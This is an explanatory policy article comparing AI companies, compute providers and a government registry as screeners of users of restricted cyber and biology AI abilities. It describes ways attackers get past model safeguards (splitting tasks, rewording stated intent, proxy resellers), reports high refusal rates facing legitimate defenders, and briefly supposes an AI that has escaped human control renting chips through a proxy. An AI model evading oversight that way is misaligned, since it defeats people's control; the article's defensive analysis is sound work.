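# Who should screen the users of frontier AI: AI companies, compute providers or a government registry

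## What does it mean to screen the users of a frontier model, and who could do it?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Anyone with an account can use most of their abilities, but the companies that offer the models reserve a few, mainly in cybersecurity and biology, for people and organizations that have passed a check. Screening users means finding out who wants a restricted ability and why, deciding whether they may have it, and monitoring how they use it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, screen their own customers. The companies that rent out AI chips could do some of this work instead, or a government could keep a single register for everybody.

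### Why reading the request is not enough

A company that runs a model often cannot tell a defender from an attacker by what they type. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might send it to fix the flaws, while someone who has stolen the code might send it to break in. Abilities that serve both purposes equally well are called "dual-use".

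Some requests can be recognized as dangerous from their content alone. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) grades a series of requests about a private codebase by how much the model would contribute to an attack. Searching for syntax errors contributes nothing, and scanning for common security flaws contributes a little. If the user also wants an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw to break in, the model does the main technical work. If the model must then find vulnerable machines on the internet and run the exploit against them, it carries out nearly all of the attack. The requests in the middle are the hardest to judge because paid security testers write exploits too.

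The user's stated purpose is little help. Linder and colleagues gave three frontier models two versions of one task: search a company's cloud storage for files with names like "password", download them, and wipe the logs. Only the opening words differed, but all three models refused one version and complied with the other. Linder and colleagues propose disregarding stated intent and scoring the technical content on five counts: its contribution to an attack, the harm the attack could do, the expertise involved, the benefit to defenders, and how often legitimate users ask for it. That should make refusals more consistent, but two people who send the same text would still get the same answer. Linder and colleagues also accept that an attacker can split a job into pieces that each look harmless.

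*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposes using evidence from outside the conversation, such as an identity document, a university post or a government certificate, because it is harder to fake than a sentence in a prompt. The system would refuse ambiguous requests by default and open each category of knowledge to users who hold the right credential. A question about the surface proteins of viruses, for example, might require a biosafety certificate. Splitting the question into pieces would then help an attacker less, since the pieces would still fall in a closed category. Wybitul estimates that even a crude version, with a check on every question about pathogens, would affect only 0.85 percent of queries. The proposal is only a design so far, and it depends on the kind of content analysis that Linder and colleagues want to improve, because the system has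 to recognize a sensitive topic before it can ask for a credential.

The case for screening users is stronger in biology, because software can compare a newly designed protein with known pathogens but cannot reliably predict whether a novel one is dangerous. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) therefore proposes checking whether the user is trustworthy and using output filters to warn human reviewers.

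Refusing everyone is not safe either, because attackers may still get similar abilities from open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), through theft, or by building their own, while defenders go without. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) calls this "offensive overhang." It proposes giving low-risk cyber abilities to as many defenders as possible, putting medium-risk ones behind customer checks, and reserving the most dangerous for a select few.

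Hospitals pay a hypothetical six-person security firm to break into their networks before criminals do. The firm wants access to restricted abilities in models from four companies, because one model may find flaws that another misses. An impostor also applies, with a registered company, a tidy website and an application copied almost word for word from the firm's. He plans to sell whatever the models find to a ransomware gang, but his first requests to a model could be identical to the firm's. Turning the firm away would be a wrongful refusal, and letting the impostor in would be a wrongful admission.

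### The parts of a know-your-customer check

Banks screen their customers through a procedure called "know your customer" (KYC). It establishes who a customer is, whether anyone has barred them, and what they want the service for. Several parts of the procedure continue long after the account opens.

Screening begins with identification, in which the customer says who it is. A security firm, for example, gives its name, address and company number. The checker then verifies those claims using evidence that the customer does not control. The international standard for banks calls for "reliable, independent source documents, data or information", as set out in *Recommendation 10* from CFATF, the Caribbean branch of the network of governments that agrees these standards. When the customer is a company, the bank must also find its beneficial owners. *Information on Complying with the Customer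 Due Diligence (CDD) Final Rule*, from the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, FinCEN, describes them as the natural persons who "own, control, and profit from" the company.

Verifying a user's identity does not show that the user is trustworthy. An impostor may really own a company that exists exactly as its papers state.

The checker then compares the names with exclusion lists. For companies that export AI chips, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends five sets of US lists: the Entity List, the Treasury's sanctions lists, the Denied Persons List, the Unverified List and the Military End-User List. Feldman and colleagues propose that providers of biological AI tools also refuse foreign terrorist organizations and people with convictions under biological weapons laws. These lists are easy to consult and their entries are seldom open to dispute, but they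 catch only people whom a government has already noticed, under names it already has.

Establishing purpose takes more judgment. The firm might show a contract in which a hospital authorizes the tests. OpenAI may ask applicants to Daybreak, its cybersecurity program, about their organization, its security skills and the defensive work they plan to do. The answers also matter once the customer starts work, because reviewers need them to judge whether the customer's behavior fits its stated purpose. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a researcher who triggers an alert by designing sequences that resemble influenza proteins. A reviewer can clear the alert if the researcher declared work on a flu vaccine, but would need an explanation if the declared subject was mitochondrial genomes.

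Reporting means sharing a suspicion with someone outside the company that first had it. Under the rules in FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), US banks must monitor customers to "identify and report suspicious transactions" and update what they know about a customer when the risk warrants it. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, suggests that AI companies could likewise send suspicious activity reports to law enforcement. The last part of screening is revocation, the withdrawal of access. Feldman and colleagues want a human to review every suspension, since a series of odd-looking requests may have an innocent explanation.

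### From the chip to the user

Whoever screens users can use only the information they receive, and several companies may separate the person using a model from the chips it runs on.

| Link in the chain | What it does | What it normally knows |
|---|---|---|
| Compute provider | Rents out chips | Who pays, for how many chips and for how long, but not the code or data on them |
| Developer | Trains the model | What the model can do, but little about users who reach it through others |
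| Deployer | Offers the model to users | The customer's account, the requests and the answers |
| Cloud marketplace or reseller | Sells access to other companies' models | The buyer's account, and the traffic too if it runs the model itself |
| Customer | Holds the account | Its own staff, its clients and the real purpose of the work |
| The customer's own users | Use the customer's product | Their own intentions |

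One company can have several of these roles. Anthropic both develops and deploys its Claude models. Amazon rents out chips through its cloud business, AWS, and is also a deployer because it sells access to Claude through a marketplace called Bedrock.

Selling a model through Amazon Bedrock changes who can monitor its users. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)*, Anthropic's staff cannot access the machines that run Claude there, and Bedrock sets the access criteria for each Claude model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps all traffic to two of these models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, though some large customers have a temporary exemption. Amazon's staff may review what automated filters flag, but Amazon does not share the stored traffic with Anthropic. Anthropic asks first-time Bedrock customers to describe their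 intended use on a form, but AWS waives the form for those who connect through one of Bedrock's technical entry points, so whether anyone asks about purpose can depend on how the customer connects.

Unauthorized resellers hide more about their users. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes proxy services that resell access to the company's models through large networks of fraudulent accounts, spread across its own service and outside cloud platforms. Anthropic can inspect each account and still not learn who is using the model.

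Honest customers can also stand between a deployer and a user. The impostor could give up on applying and instead sign up for another company's security product, which passes requests to a model in the background. OpenAI's *Safety checks* recommends, but does not require, that businesses attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can block one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier* tells businesses to scramble the username or email address first, so that OpenAI can recognize a repeat offender on that product without learning a name. OpenAI is stricter with Daybreak, and forbids customers to resell the access or build it into anything that outsiders use.

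### Three candidates

Deployers are the obvious choice to screen users because they control the restricted ability and, unless a marketplace runs the model for them, hold users' requests and the model's answers. The drawback is that the six-person firm must prove the same facts to four companies, each with its own form and criteria.

Egan and Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) argues that the US government should make sure compute providers check their customers, partly to gain warning of sudden advances in AI and partly to close loopholes in export controls. Those customers were mostly meant to be AI developers renting large numbers of chips. BlueDot Impact would also have cloud companies check those who build models, and would have AI companies check those who use them. The security firm would come to a compute provider's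 attention only if it rented chips itself, for instance to run an open-weight model. Compute providers would therefore have a narrower job than "KYC for compute" suggests, but no deployer could do it, because an open-weight model may have no deployer.

A central registry would be one official list of people and organizations cleared for restricted abilities or barred from them. The firm would apply once, and all four deployers would check its entry. The US executive order of June 2026 already gives the government a part in deciding who gets a model first, though this role is far more limited than keeping a register of users. According to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, the order provides for a voluntary government preview of certain models before any other "trusted partner" gets access.

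In AI policy, "registry" also has an older meaning, a register of models rather than users. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that developers confidentially tell a government office about each large model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, and that the law forbid anyone to deploy or use an unregistered model. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) worked out the plan in detail, with registration before public release and a review of each entry twice a year. Users have one duty in that plan, to verify that the model they use is registered. A hospital could use the register to check whether a model is registered, but not whether the six people offering to test its network are who they say they are. The two kinds of register could still work together, since a government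 that has classified models by capability has a basis for deciding which ones need screened users.

### Five functions that can sit in different hands

Screening consists of at least five jobs: setting the criteria, verifying identity, deciding eligibility, monitoring use and revoking access. Each can be centralized or distributed independently of the others, so choosing one of the three candidates to do them all would be a mistake, or at least premature.

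| Function | Central version | Distributed version |
|---|---|---|
| Setting criteria | One public rule on who qualifies | Each deployer writes its own terms |
| Verifying identity | One check that every deployer accepts | Each deployer inspects the documents again |
| Deciding eligibility | One decision that binds every deployer | Each deployer decides for its own models |
| Monitoring use | Deployers send usage records to one office | Each deployer watches its own traffic |
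| Revoking access | One decision closes every account | Each deployer closes only its own |

The arguments differ from row to row. The firm's ownership is the same whichever of the four deployers checks it, so a fourth inspection of the same papers adds little beyond another chance to spot a forgery. Eligibility rules can vary more, because a deployer with a weaker model can reasonably ask for less, and Feldman and colleagues would tie the strictness of the test to the risk of the tool. Monitoring requires access to requests and answers, so a central office could do it only if deployers handed over copies.

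Feldman and colleagues combine the two columns in their plan for biological AI tools. A researcher's own institution verifies their identity and vouches for the project. The company that hosts the tool decides which institutions to trust and monitors use. Governments supply the exclusion lists. Hosts record the users whose access they revoke in a shared registry, because otherwise a user who loses access at one host could move straight to another. Feldman and colleagues attribute the plan's effectiveness to responsibility being "distributed rather than centralized", but the government lists and the shared registry are both centralized. The plan also relies on universities and laboratories that already supervise their researchers. A six-person security firm has no such institution, and it is not obvious who would vouch for it other than one of its hospital clients.

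With pooled revocation, if one deployer caught the impostor, the other three could close the impostor's accounts the same day. But the firm could lose all four of its accounts if one deployer mistook its legitimate attack on a hospital network for a crime.

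## How do AI companies screen their own users?

One AI company's decision about a user doesn't bind any other, so each company that restricts a capability decides for itself who may use it. OpenAI's cybersecurity program began as a pilot in February 2026 and now has several levels of access, with stricter checks at each level. Anthropic gave its strongest cyber model to partners it chose, and it also refuses some customers because of who owns them.

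### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, alongside the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Automated monitors would look for suspicious cyber activity in users' requests. People whose honest work might set off the monitors could verify their identity to face fewer obstacles. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group.

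That combination complicates one argument for such programs. Wybitul points out that a check can help some users and harm none if a company requires it only for requests it would otherwise refuse, because anyone who dislikes the check can accept the refusal. The argument fails if the company also starts refusing requests it used to answer. OpenAI warned at the launch that its safeguards might interfere with security professionals' work while it adjusted them. In August, Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across frontier models. For some of them, trusted access probably restored help that newer safeguards had blocked.

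In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced more tiers for customers willing to prove more about themselves. Customers in the highest tiers received GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's general model that refuses fewer requests and can analyze software without its source code. OpenAI was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, but it offered the new model first to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers. Two days later, OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participating companies, eight of them banks or investment firms. The US and UK governments' AI testing bodies also received the model to evaluate its abilities and safeguards.

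OpenAI sorted the program into two tiers in August, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. By September 3, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organizations and workspaces were using it. (Without the number of applicants, that figure is no guide to how strict the checks are.) In November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a stronger model, which needs an approval of its own. OpenAI now distinguishes these levels:

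| Level | Who can get it | Extra checks | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | None | General models with ordinary safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organizations | Identity check and hardware key for individuals; business check for organizations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for work such as code review and malware analysis |
| Daybreak Red | Organizations, apart from a few individual exceptions | Separate approval and stronger verification | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and fewer refusals on the newest general models |
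| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organizations | Approval for this model, plus tighter network security | The strongest cyber model in the program |

### What an applicant has to prove

An individual must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. The applicant then registers at least two ways of signing in, including a physical security key, which is a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy off it. Once these are registered, passwords and text-message codes stop working for that account. The applicant then goes through an identity check, in which a company called Persona processes a photo of a government ID (Willison, 2026). Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that OpenAI considers other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device.

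The hardware rule took effect on September 1, 2026, according to Yubico (2026), which makes such keys. OpenAI gave existing members until October 1 to comply, and those who did not would fall back to standard access. According to Biometric Update, the ID check ties a real person to the account, and the key keeps other people out of it afterwards. A criminal who tricks a verified researcher into revealing a password therefore cannot sign in with the password alone. The key does not stop an impostor who passes the ID check, because he would be signing in to his own account with his own key.

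OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a different process for organizations. The organization fills in a form, and Persona then emails its contact person to verify the business. OpenAI also checks the organization's eligibility and suitability before deciding whether to grant it access to Blue, Red or both. If OpenAI approves, an administrator must still turn on access for particular staff or projects. Organizations that use Red must also require staff to sign in through a single company-managed login.

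In these decisions, OpenAI says it weighs identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. The last factor resembles an idea from the literature on "differential access", the strategy of shaping who gets an ability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Its proponents would judge defenders on how securely they can handle a powerful tool and how much other people depend on what they protect. A supplier of hospital software might therefore qualify before a corner shop. For the most dangerous abilities, the operator could keep the model private, run simulated attacks for clients and give them only the results.

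OpenAI's partner program includes a mild version of that last option, called "managed services." OpenAI lets a partner's trained staff operate the model, and the partner's customers receive the results.

The six-person security firm may need this arrangement. OpenAI permits penetration testing, meaning authorized attempts to break in, on systems that a customer does not own, provided the owner has agreed. But the OpenAI guide for organizations restricts Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services", which are what the firm sells. The two rules are hard to reconcile. The safest reading is that the firm should apply as a partner, and OpenAI would then judge whether the firm's way of working suits the program.

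### What approval unlocks

Users with different levels of access can get different responses to the same request. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) starts with a request for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The ordinary model declined and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on. When OpenAI then asked for a test of the exploit against a live website, the trusted access version declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber built the attack and tried it on a local test server.

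The second request did not show who owned the website. OpenAI establishes a customer's identity once, but permission to attack a system has to come from each system's owner. To keep users to authorized targets, OpenAI relies on legal attestations, restrictions on approved use, and monitoring. It makes any wider access depend on better evidence of which systems users are targeting and whether they have authorization.

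Filters around a model block some requests, and the model's own training makes it decline some of those that get through. Daybreak Blue removes the filters from GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, but doesn't change its training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) measured the effect on a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0 percent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which only Red customers can use, completed 95.0 percent. Customers therefore need Red approval to get help with nearly all requests of this kind. These requests came from the hardest part of the field, so Blue may still be useful for routine code review.

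Much of the benefit of that approval seems to come from fewer refusals rather than greater skill. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than the general model at turning known flaws into exploits, but worse at finding flaws and writing them up, and worse on a harder exploit test at the standard length. Still, OpenAI used it to find two unknown flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, which an attacker could have combined, so approving the wrong user at this level could be harmful.

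A company can also set different terms for different models. OpenAI relaxes the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol for Blue customers, but on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol, only Red customers get fewer refusals. Red customers must switch the program on before it affects a request.

Wybitul would divide access more finely, by topic, and not every closed topic would require a professional certificate. Protocols for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, for example, would require only an ID check, which existing services provide for less than two dollars per user. When the system has high confidence that an answer falls in a closed category, it could refuse and name the credential the user needs. In a borderline case, it might answer but keep a closer log.

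Wybitul considers three ways to recognize a closed category. A company could train separate models that lack the restricted knowledge, which is hard to defeat but could require dozens of versions. It could confine each subject to its own module inside one model and check the user's credentials whenever that module became active, though nobody had tested this. Or it could put filters around the model, which is the most practical choice, but the filters are often less capable than the model they monitor, so attackers can sometimes get past them. OpenAI's program combines the first and third approaches, with adjustable filters and a separately trained cyber model, although that model differs mainly in which tasks it will perform rather than in its knowledge. One extra model for one field is manageable, but a separate model for every sensitive topic in biology would be harder to manage.

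### Selected partners and barred owners

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7, a week before OpenAI added its tiers. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, it gave select partners early access to a model called Mythos for defensive work. OpenAI takes applications from anyone who thinks they qualify, whereas Glasswing began with organizations that Anthropic had picked. Picking a few partners makes it much harder for an impostor to get access, because a convincing website isn't enough. It also leaves out honest firms that Anthropic hasn't heard of, likely including a six-person company.

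The US government has since become involved in both companies' lists. After a US order forced Anthropic to withdraw the later Mythos 5, the model returned first to a small group of cyber defenders, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. OpenAI told the government who would take part in its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, but said it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default (Fortune, 2026).

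Anthropic also bars some customers regardless of what they intend to do. It refuses companies that are more than 50 percent owned by entities in China and other countries it considers adversarial, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. The rule applies wherever a subsidiary is located, so a Chinese company cannot avoid it by setting up an office in Singapore. Anthropic's reason is national security. The rule is clearer than any test of purpose because it depends on ownership share, which a customer can document. But it also excludes a harmless translation business with a Chinese parent, and it does not by itself exclude a company with 49 percent Chinese ownership.

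OpenAI also limits where it offers Daybreak and has been tightening restrictions on "high-risk entities and jurisdictions", according to the FIDO Alliance's *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models behind a physical security key*.

In biology, OpenAI offers trusted access to a model called GPT-Rosalind and has extended that access to selected US government and allied partners working on public health and biodefense. These partners qualify through their institution and its mission. Wybitul's biosafety certificate would instead admit a qualified scientist at an obscure laboratory on the same terms as one at a national institute.

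### What happens after a refusal

Applicants whom OpenAI rejects have little recourse, because nobody who can change the result hears their side. OpenAI sometimes offers a second attempt at verification, but if the account remains ineligible, support staff cannot override the decision, grant access or give details of the checks behind it.

Companies sometimes make mistakes when they screen users. OpenAI has acknowledged that it removed access from some individual Blue members while correcting a fault in its verification process. It apologized and told them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one user says that support staff confirmed the error, but that the new application ended with the message that the user's identity "couldn't be verified or your account is ineligible at this time".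 From this message, users can't tell whether the problem is one they could fix, such as a blurred photo, or whether OpenAI considers them ineligible, which they can do nothing about.

A second poster reported the same message even though Persona's check had succeeded. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, this security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic's verification program, CVP, had accepted them at once, but that OpenAI's support staff could neither escalate the case nor find out what was wrong. Two complaints don't show how often OpenAI refuses users, and OpenAI may have had a reason it did not share. But the second case suggests that a valid ID is not enough to gain access, and that two AI companies can reach opposite decisions about the same person.

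### What a deployer can and cannot see

A deployer's main advantage is that it can compare what customers do with what they said they would do. Suppose the security firm declares that it will test three hospitals, and its account then starts probing a bank. A deployer that holds the requests and answers can notice the mismatch, ask for the bank's authorization and suspend the account if none arrives. A central registry would have only the firm's entry, which was correct when it was made, so it would miss the change. The deployer can also respond proportionately, for example by withdrawing the cyber model but leaving the customer's ordinary account open.

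This depends on having the records. Some business customers use "zero data retention", which means the deployer does not keep their requests and answers. They may have good reasons, since a security firm's requests can describe unpatched holes in a hospital's network. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit such uses of its permissive models because it could not see how they were being used. It has since compromised on its strongest cyber model by generally requiring projects with zero data retention to also set up what its guide calls "Private Safety Processing".

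Cloud marketplaces raise a similar problem. In April OpenAI conceded that when customers reach its models through another company's platform, it may be less able to see directly who is using them, in what environment and for what purpose. It has responded by continuing to decide which customers to admit. OpenAI offers both tiers through Amazon's Bedrock marketplace, but only to customers already enrolled in its own program, according to *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026). Anthropic leaves the access criteria to Bedrock. Its ownership rule still applies to customers who come through outside clouds, according to Outlook Business, but the cloud company holds these customers' accounts and is better placed to find out who owns them.

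OpenAI announced in September that its partners offer more than 35 products and services containing its Daybreak cyber models. OpenAI vets the partners, and the partners deal with the hospitals, banks and water utilities that use the products. OpenAI tries to contain the risk by limiting these products to "bounded" workflows and "curated outputs", so a customer might receive a list of flaws but be unable to ask the model for anything else. These limits should help, although they make the partner's design choices part of the screening, and unauthorized resellers offer no assurance that they apply similar limits.

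Even with perfect records, an AI company sees only its own traffic. The impostor could use one company's model to search for software flaws and another's to write the exploits. Neither company would see both steps, and the search might look like ordinary code review.

### Criteria the company writes for itself

Deployers also earn money from the customers they admit. Individual access to Daybreak requires a paid plan, and when OpenAI added its tiers in April, enterprise teams applied through an account representative, according to SecureWorld's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.4-Cyber, Expands Trusted Access Program* (2026). OpenAI says that a contract or purchase does not guarantee access. It has also committed a billion dollars to subsidized access, training and support, with priority for water utilities, local governments, community banks and others with little money for security. This makes it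 harder to argue that OpenAI admits whoever pays. But OpenAI wants defenders to use up the subsidy within about six months, which could also create pressure to approve people quickly. OpenAI still has a reason to screen carefully, because a ransomware attack traced to an approved customer would be a disaster for the company.

The criteria are harder to assess. OpenAI says it wants "clear, objective criteria" and automated decisions so that it does not choose arbitrarily among legitimate users. Some of its requirements are clear and objective, such as the age limit and the hardware key. But whether an applicant can strengthen the cybersecurity ecosystem is a matter of judgment, and rejected applicants cannot find out how OpenAI judged them on it. OpenAI could publish more detailed reasons, but they would also be available to impostors.

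OpenAI's broader defense is that it is neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It would rather base access on evidence about each user and admit as many legitimate defenders as it can. OpenAI still decides centrally who can use its own models, but unlike a refusal from a single register, its refusal applies only to those models. The researcher it turned away could keep working with Anthropic's models, and an impostor it turned away could try to do the same.

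## What can compute providers check, and what can they not see?

If every AI company turns a person away, that person can still run an open-weight model on rented chips. The compute provider may then be the only business able to screen them.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that US cloud companies had no duty to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. They wanted the US Department of Commerce to require these checks, but only for customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. The scheme would mainly bind large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. They also considered including companies that train models on their own chips, since those companies have no outside provider to check them.

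The threshold would be a total number of calculations, which AI researchers call operations. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the number used to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Cloud companies bill for each hour a customer uses a chip, and they know how fast each type of chip is, so they can estimate a customer's total from its bills without looking at its code or data.

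The government would review the threshold regularly. It might lower the threshold if better training methods let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations, or raise it if society became better at coping with such models.

Most customers above the threshold would be easy to identify in advance, because an order for thousands of chips usually goes through a sales team and the provider already wants to know whether the customer can pay. Other customers might reach the threshold gradually, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of it. A customer who reached 100 percent without completing the check would lose access. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less computing power than a frontier developer or at least as much.

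A company could cross the threshold while developing a model whose final training run falls well below it, because developers run many experiments before that run. Egan and Heim estimate that a whole project may take two to four times as many operations as the final run.

### What the provider would verify, report and refuse

A company above the threshold would give the provider its proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, and the names of its directors, senior managers and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, the provider would also collect any aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government ID number. Egan and Heim take their definition of a beneficial owner from US company-reporting rules, which include anyone who has substantial control of a company or owns at least 25 percent of it. The provider would then check this information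 against government registers. Egan and Heim expect this to be manageable because companies already have to give their banks much of the same information.

The customer would also describe in general terms what it wants the chips for. If it planned to rent them out, the provider would look into the companies that would use them. Egan and Heim also see identity checks as a way to stop an AI system that has escaped human control from renting chips. Requiring customers to be real legal entities would make that harder, although the system could still find a person or company to act for it.

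The provider would report customers to the government if they were on US sanctions or export-control lists, had unclear funding, or had strong links to a country of concern. Evidence of such links could include the owners' location, the board's connections or large flows of data to and from the country. The provider would also report anyone who asked for far more computing power than the leading models of the day require. Such a request could give the government early warning of a jump in AI capabilities, though it would not be evidence of wrongdoing by the customer.

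A report would not automatically lead to a refusal. That matters because some of the warning signs are weak, and a board member's ties to a country of concern may amount to little more than an old university job. Egan and Heim would reserve refusal for stronger grounds:

- The customer has not completed the check by the time it reaches the threshold.
- The customer is on the Entity List, a US list of organizations subject to export restrictions, and has no license.
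- The customer will not explain where its money comes from.
- The government orders the provider to pause or end the service because the customer has broken the rules.

If the government required AI developers to meet safety and security standards, a compute provider could also ask, before granting access, for confirmation that the customer met them.

Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers, which a bill in Congress had proposed in July 2023. Their main argument was that a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, whereas the United States cannot recall a chip after exporting it. A ban might also encourage China to build its own alternatives, leaving the US government with less information and less influence. The argument for keeping these customers is strongest if someone is monitoring them and is willing to cut them off.

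### Compute providers as intermediaries

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Egan and several co-authors, develops the idea further and describes four jobs for compute providers: protecting the models on their machines, keeping records, verifying what customers are doing, and acting against those who break the rules. Much of the case is practical. A few large companies control much of the computing power that AI developers rent, and each can switch off a customer's machines, so a regulator would find it easier to work with those companies than to search for every developer.

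The four jobs require different amounts of knowledge. A cloud company can record chip-hours with little extra effort, but it cannot easily verify that a customer tested a model properly for dangerous abilities. It would probably have to rely on the developer's documents or an outside evaluator. It might then be enforcing other people's judgments, which is a reasonable job for a cloud company but a more limited one than verifying the tests itself.

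The government would also have to check the providers. Egan and Heim worry that a new regulator would know much less than the companies it supervised and might not notice if their checks were poor. They suggest rewards for whistleblowers, spot checks on customers, and fines large enough to matter.

### What a provider can see

The provider's best evidence comes from running the business. Some further evidence is available only if it asks the customer or takes extra measurements.

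| Evidence | How the provider gets it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts and bills | It needs them to get paid | Who pays, and how much |
| Type of chip and chip-hours | It needs them to calculate the bill | The most operations the customer could have performed |
| Layout of the chips | The customer specifies it in the order | Whether the chips are connected in a way that suits large training runs |
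| Network patterns | It measures the volume and timing of traffic | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running one |
| Ownership papers | It asks the customer and checks registers | Who controls the customer |

A large training run usually keeps thousands of closely connected chips busy for weeks, constantly exchanging results. A service that answers users' questions can run on many separate groups of chips, and its traffic often rises and falls with the working day. Egan and Heim hoped these patterns would help a provider tell the two apart without reading any data. If a customer said it was running a finished model but its chips' activity looked like training, the provider could ask why.

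These signs have become harder to interpret. Developers now do much of their training by having a model attempt a task many times and rewarding the successful attempts. Generating the attempts is the same kind of work as answering users, and it can run on chips that are only loosely connected. A provider may still notice that a project is large but be less certain what it is.

The provider does not normally see the customer's prompts, code or model, and it does not know who the customer's own users are. Privacy clauses in cloud contracts usually prevent it from looking. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which protects data while the chips process it, so even the provider cannot read it. A customer can state its purpose on a form, but Egan and Heim acknowledge that the provider may have no good way to verify it.

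A cloud company that also deploys AI models, as Amazon does through Bedrock, may be able to read one customer's prompts while knowing almost nothing about what another customer runs on chips in the same building.

### Why training is visible and use is not

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can perform about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second during training. That is about 40 percent of its theoretical maximum, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The time that one chip would need is:

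10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 69 million hours.

A developer would therefore need about 69 million chip-hours. With 30,000 chips, the run would take a little over three months. At an illustrative price of two dollars per chip-hour, it would cost about $139 million. A cloud company is unlikely to overlook a customer of that size, regardless of the name on the account.

The developer could try to hide the run by dividing it among several cloud companies. Egan and Heim recommend that providers share information to catch this, although US competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other. Splitting a run is technically difficult because chips in distant buildings exchange results more slowly. But a patient developer could still split some of the work, and each provider would see only its own part.

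Running a finished model takes far less computing power. An open-weight model with a trillion parameters (the learned numbers that determine its behavior), each stored in half a byte, takes up 500 gigabytes. A standard server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of fast memory, which leaves some space for the user's requests. A larger model, or one stored more precisely, might need a few such servers.

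One eight-chip server uses 5,760 chip-hours in a 30-day month. The training run above takes about 12,000 times as many. Even if the server's chips performed useful operations at the same rate as in training, it would need almost a thousand years to reach 10^26 operations. A threshold set for frontier training would never flag this customer, and one low enough to do so would also flag a huge number of ordinary businesses.

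The six-person security firm might rent one of these servers to search a hospital's software for flaws, because the hospital does not want its code sent to an AI company. The impostor could rent an identical server, load the same model and search for flaws to sell. Both would pay by card and keep eight chips busy during working hours, so the provider could not tell which customer had the hospital's permission.

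Egan and Heim left the running of finished models out of their scheme, and they acknowledged that some smaller models already raised concerns about chemical weapons and cyberattacks. The scheme would help the government see who was building frontier models but would do little to control who used them.

### A broader check that stalled

The US government had already considered checking smaller customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers, to combat malicious cyber activity. Egan and Heim suggested combining the two ideas, with a light check for cloud customers in general and a much fuller one for those above the training threshold.

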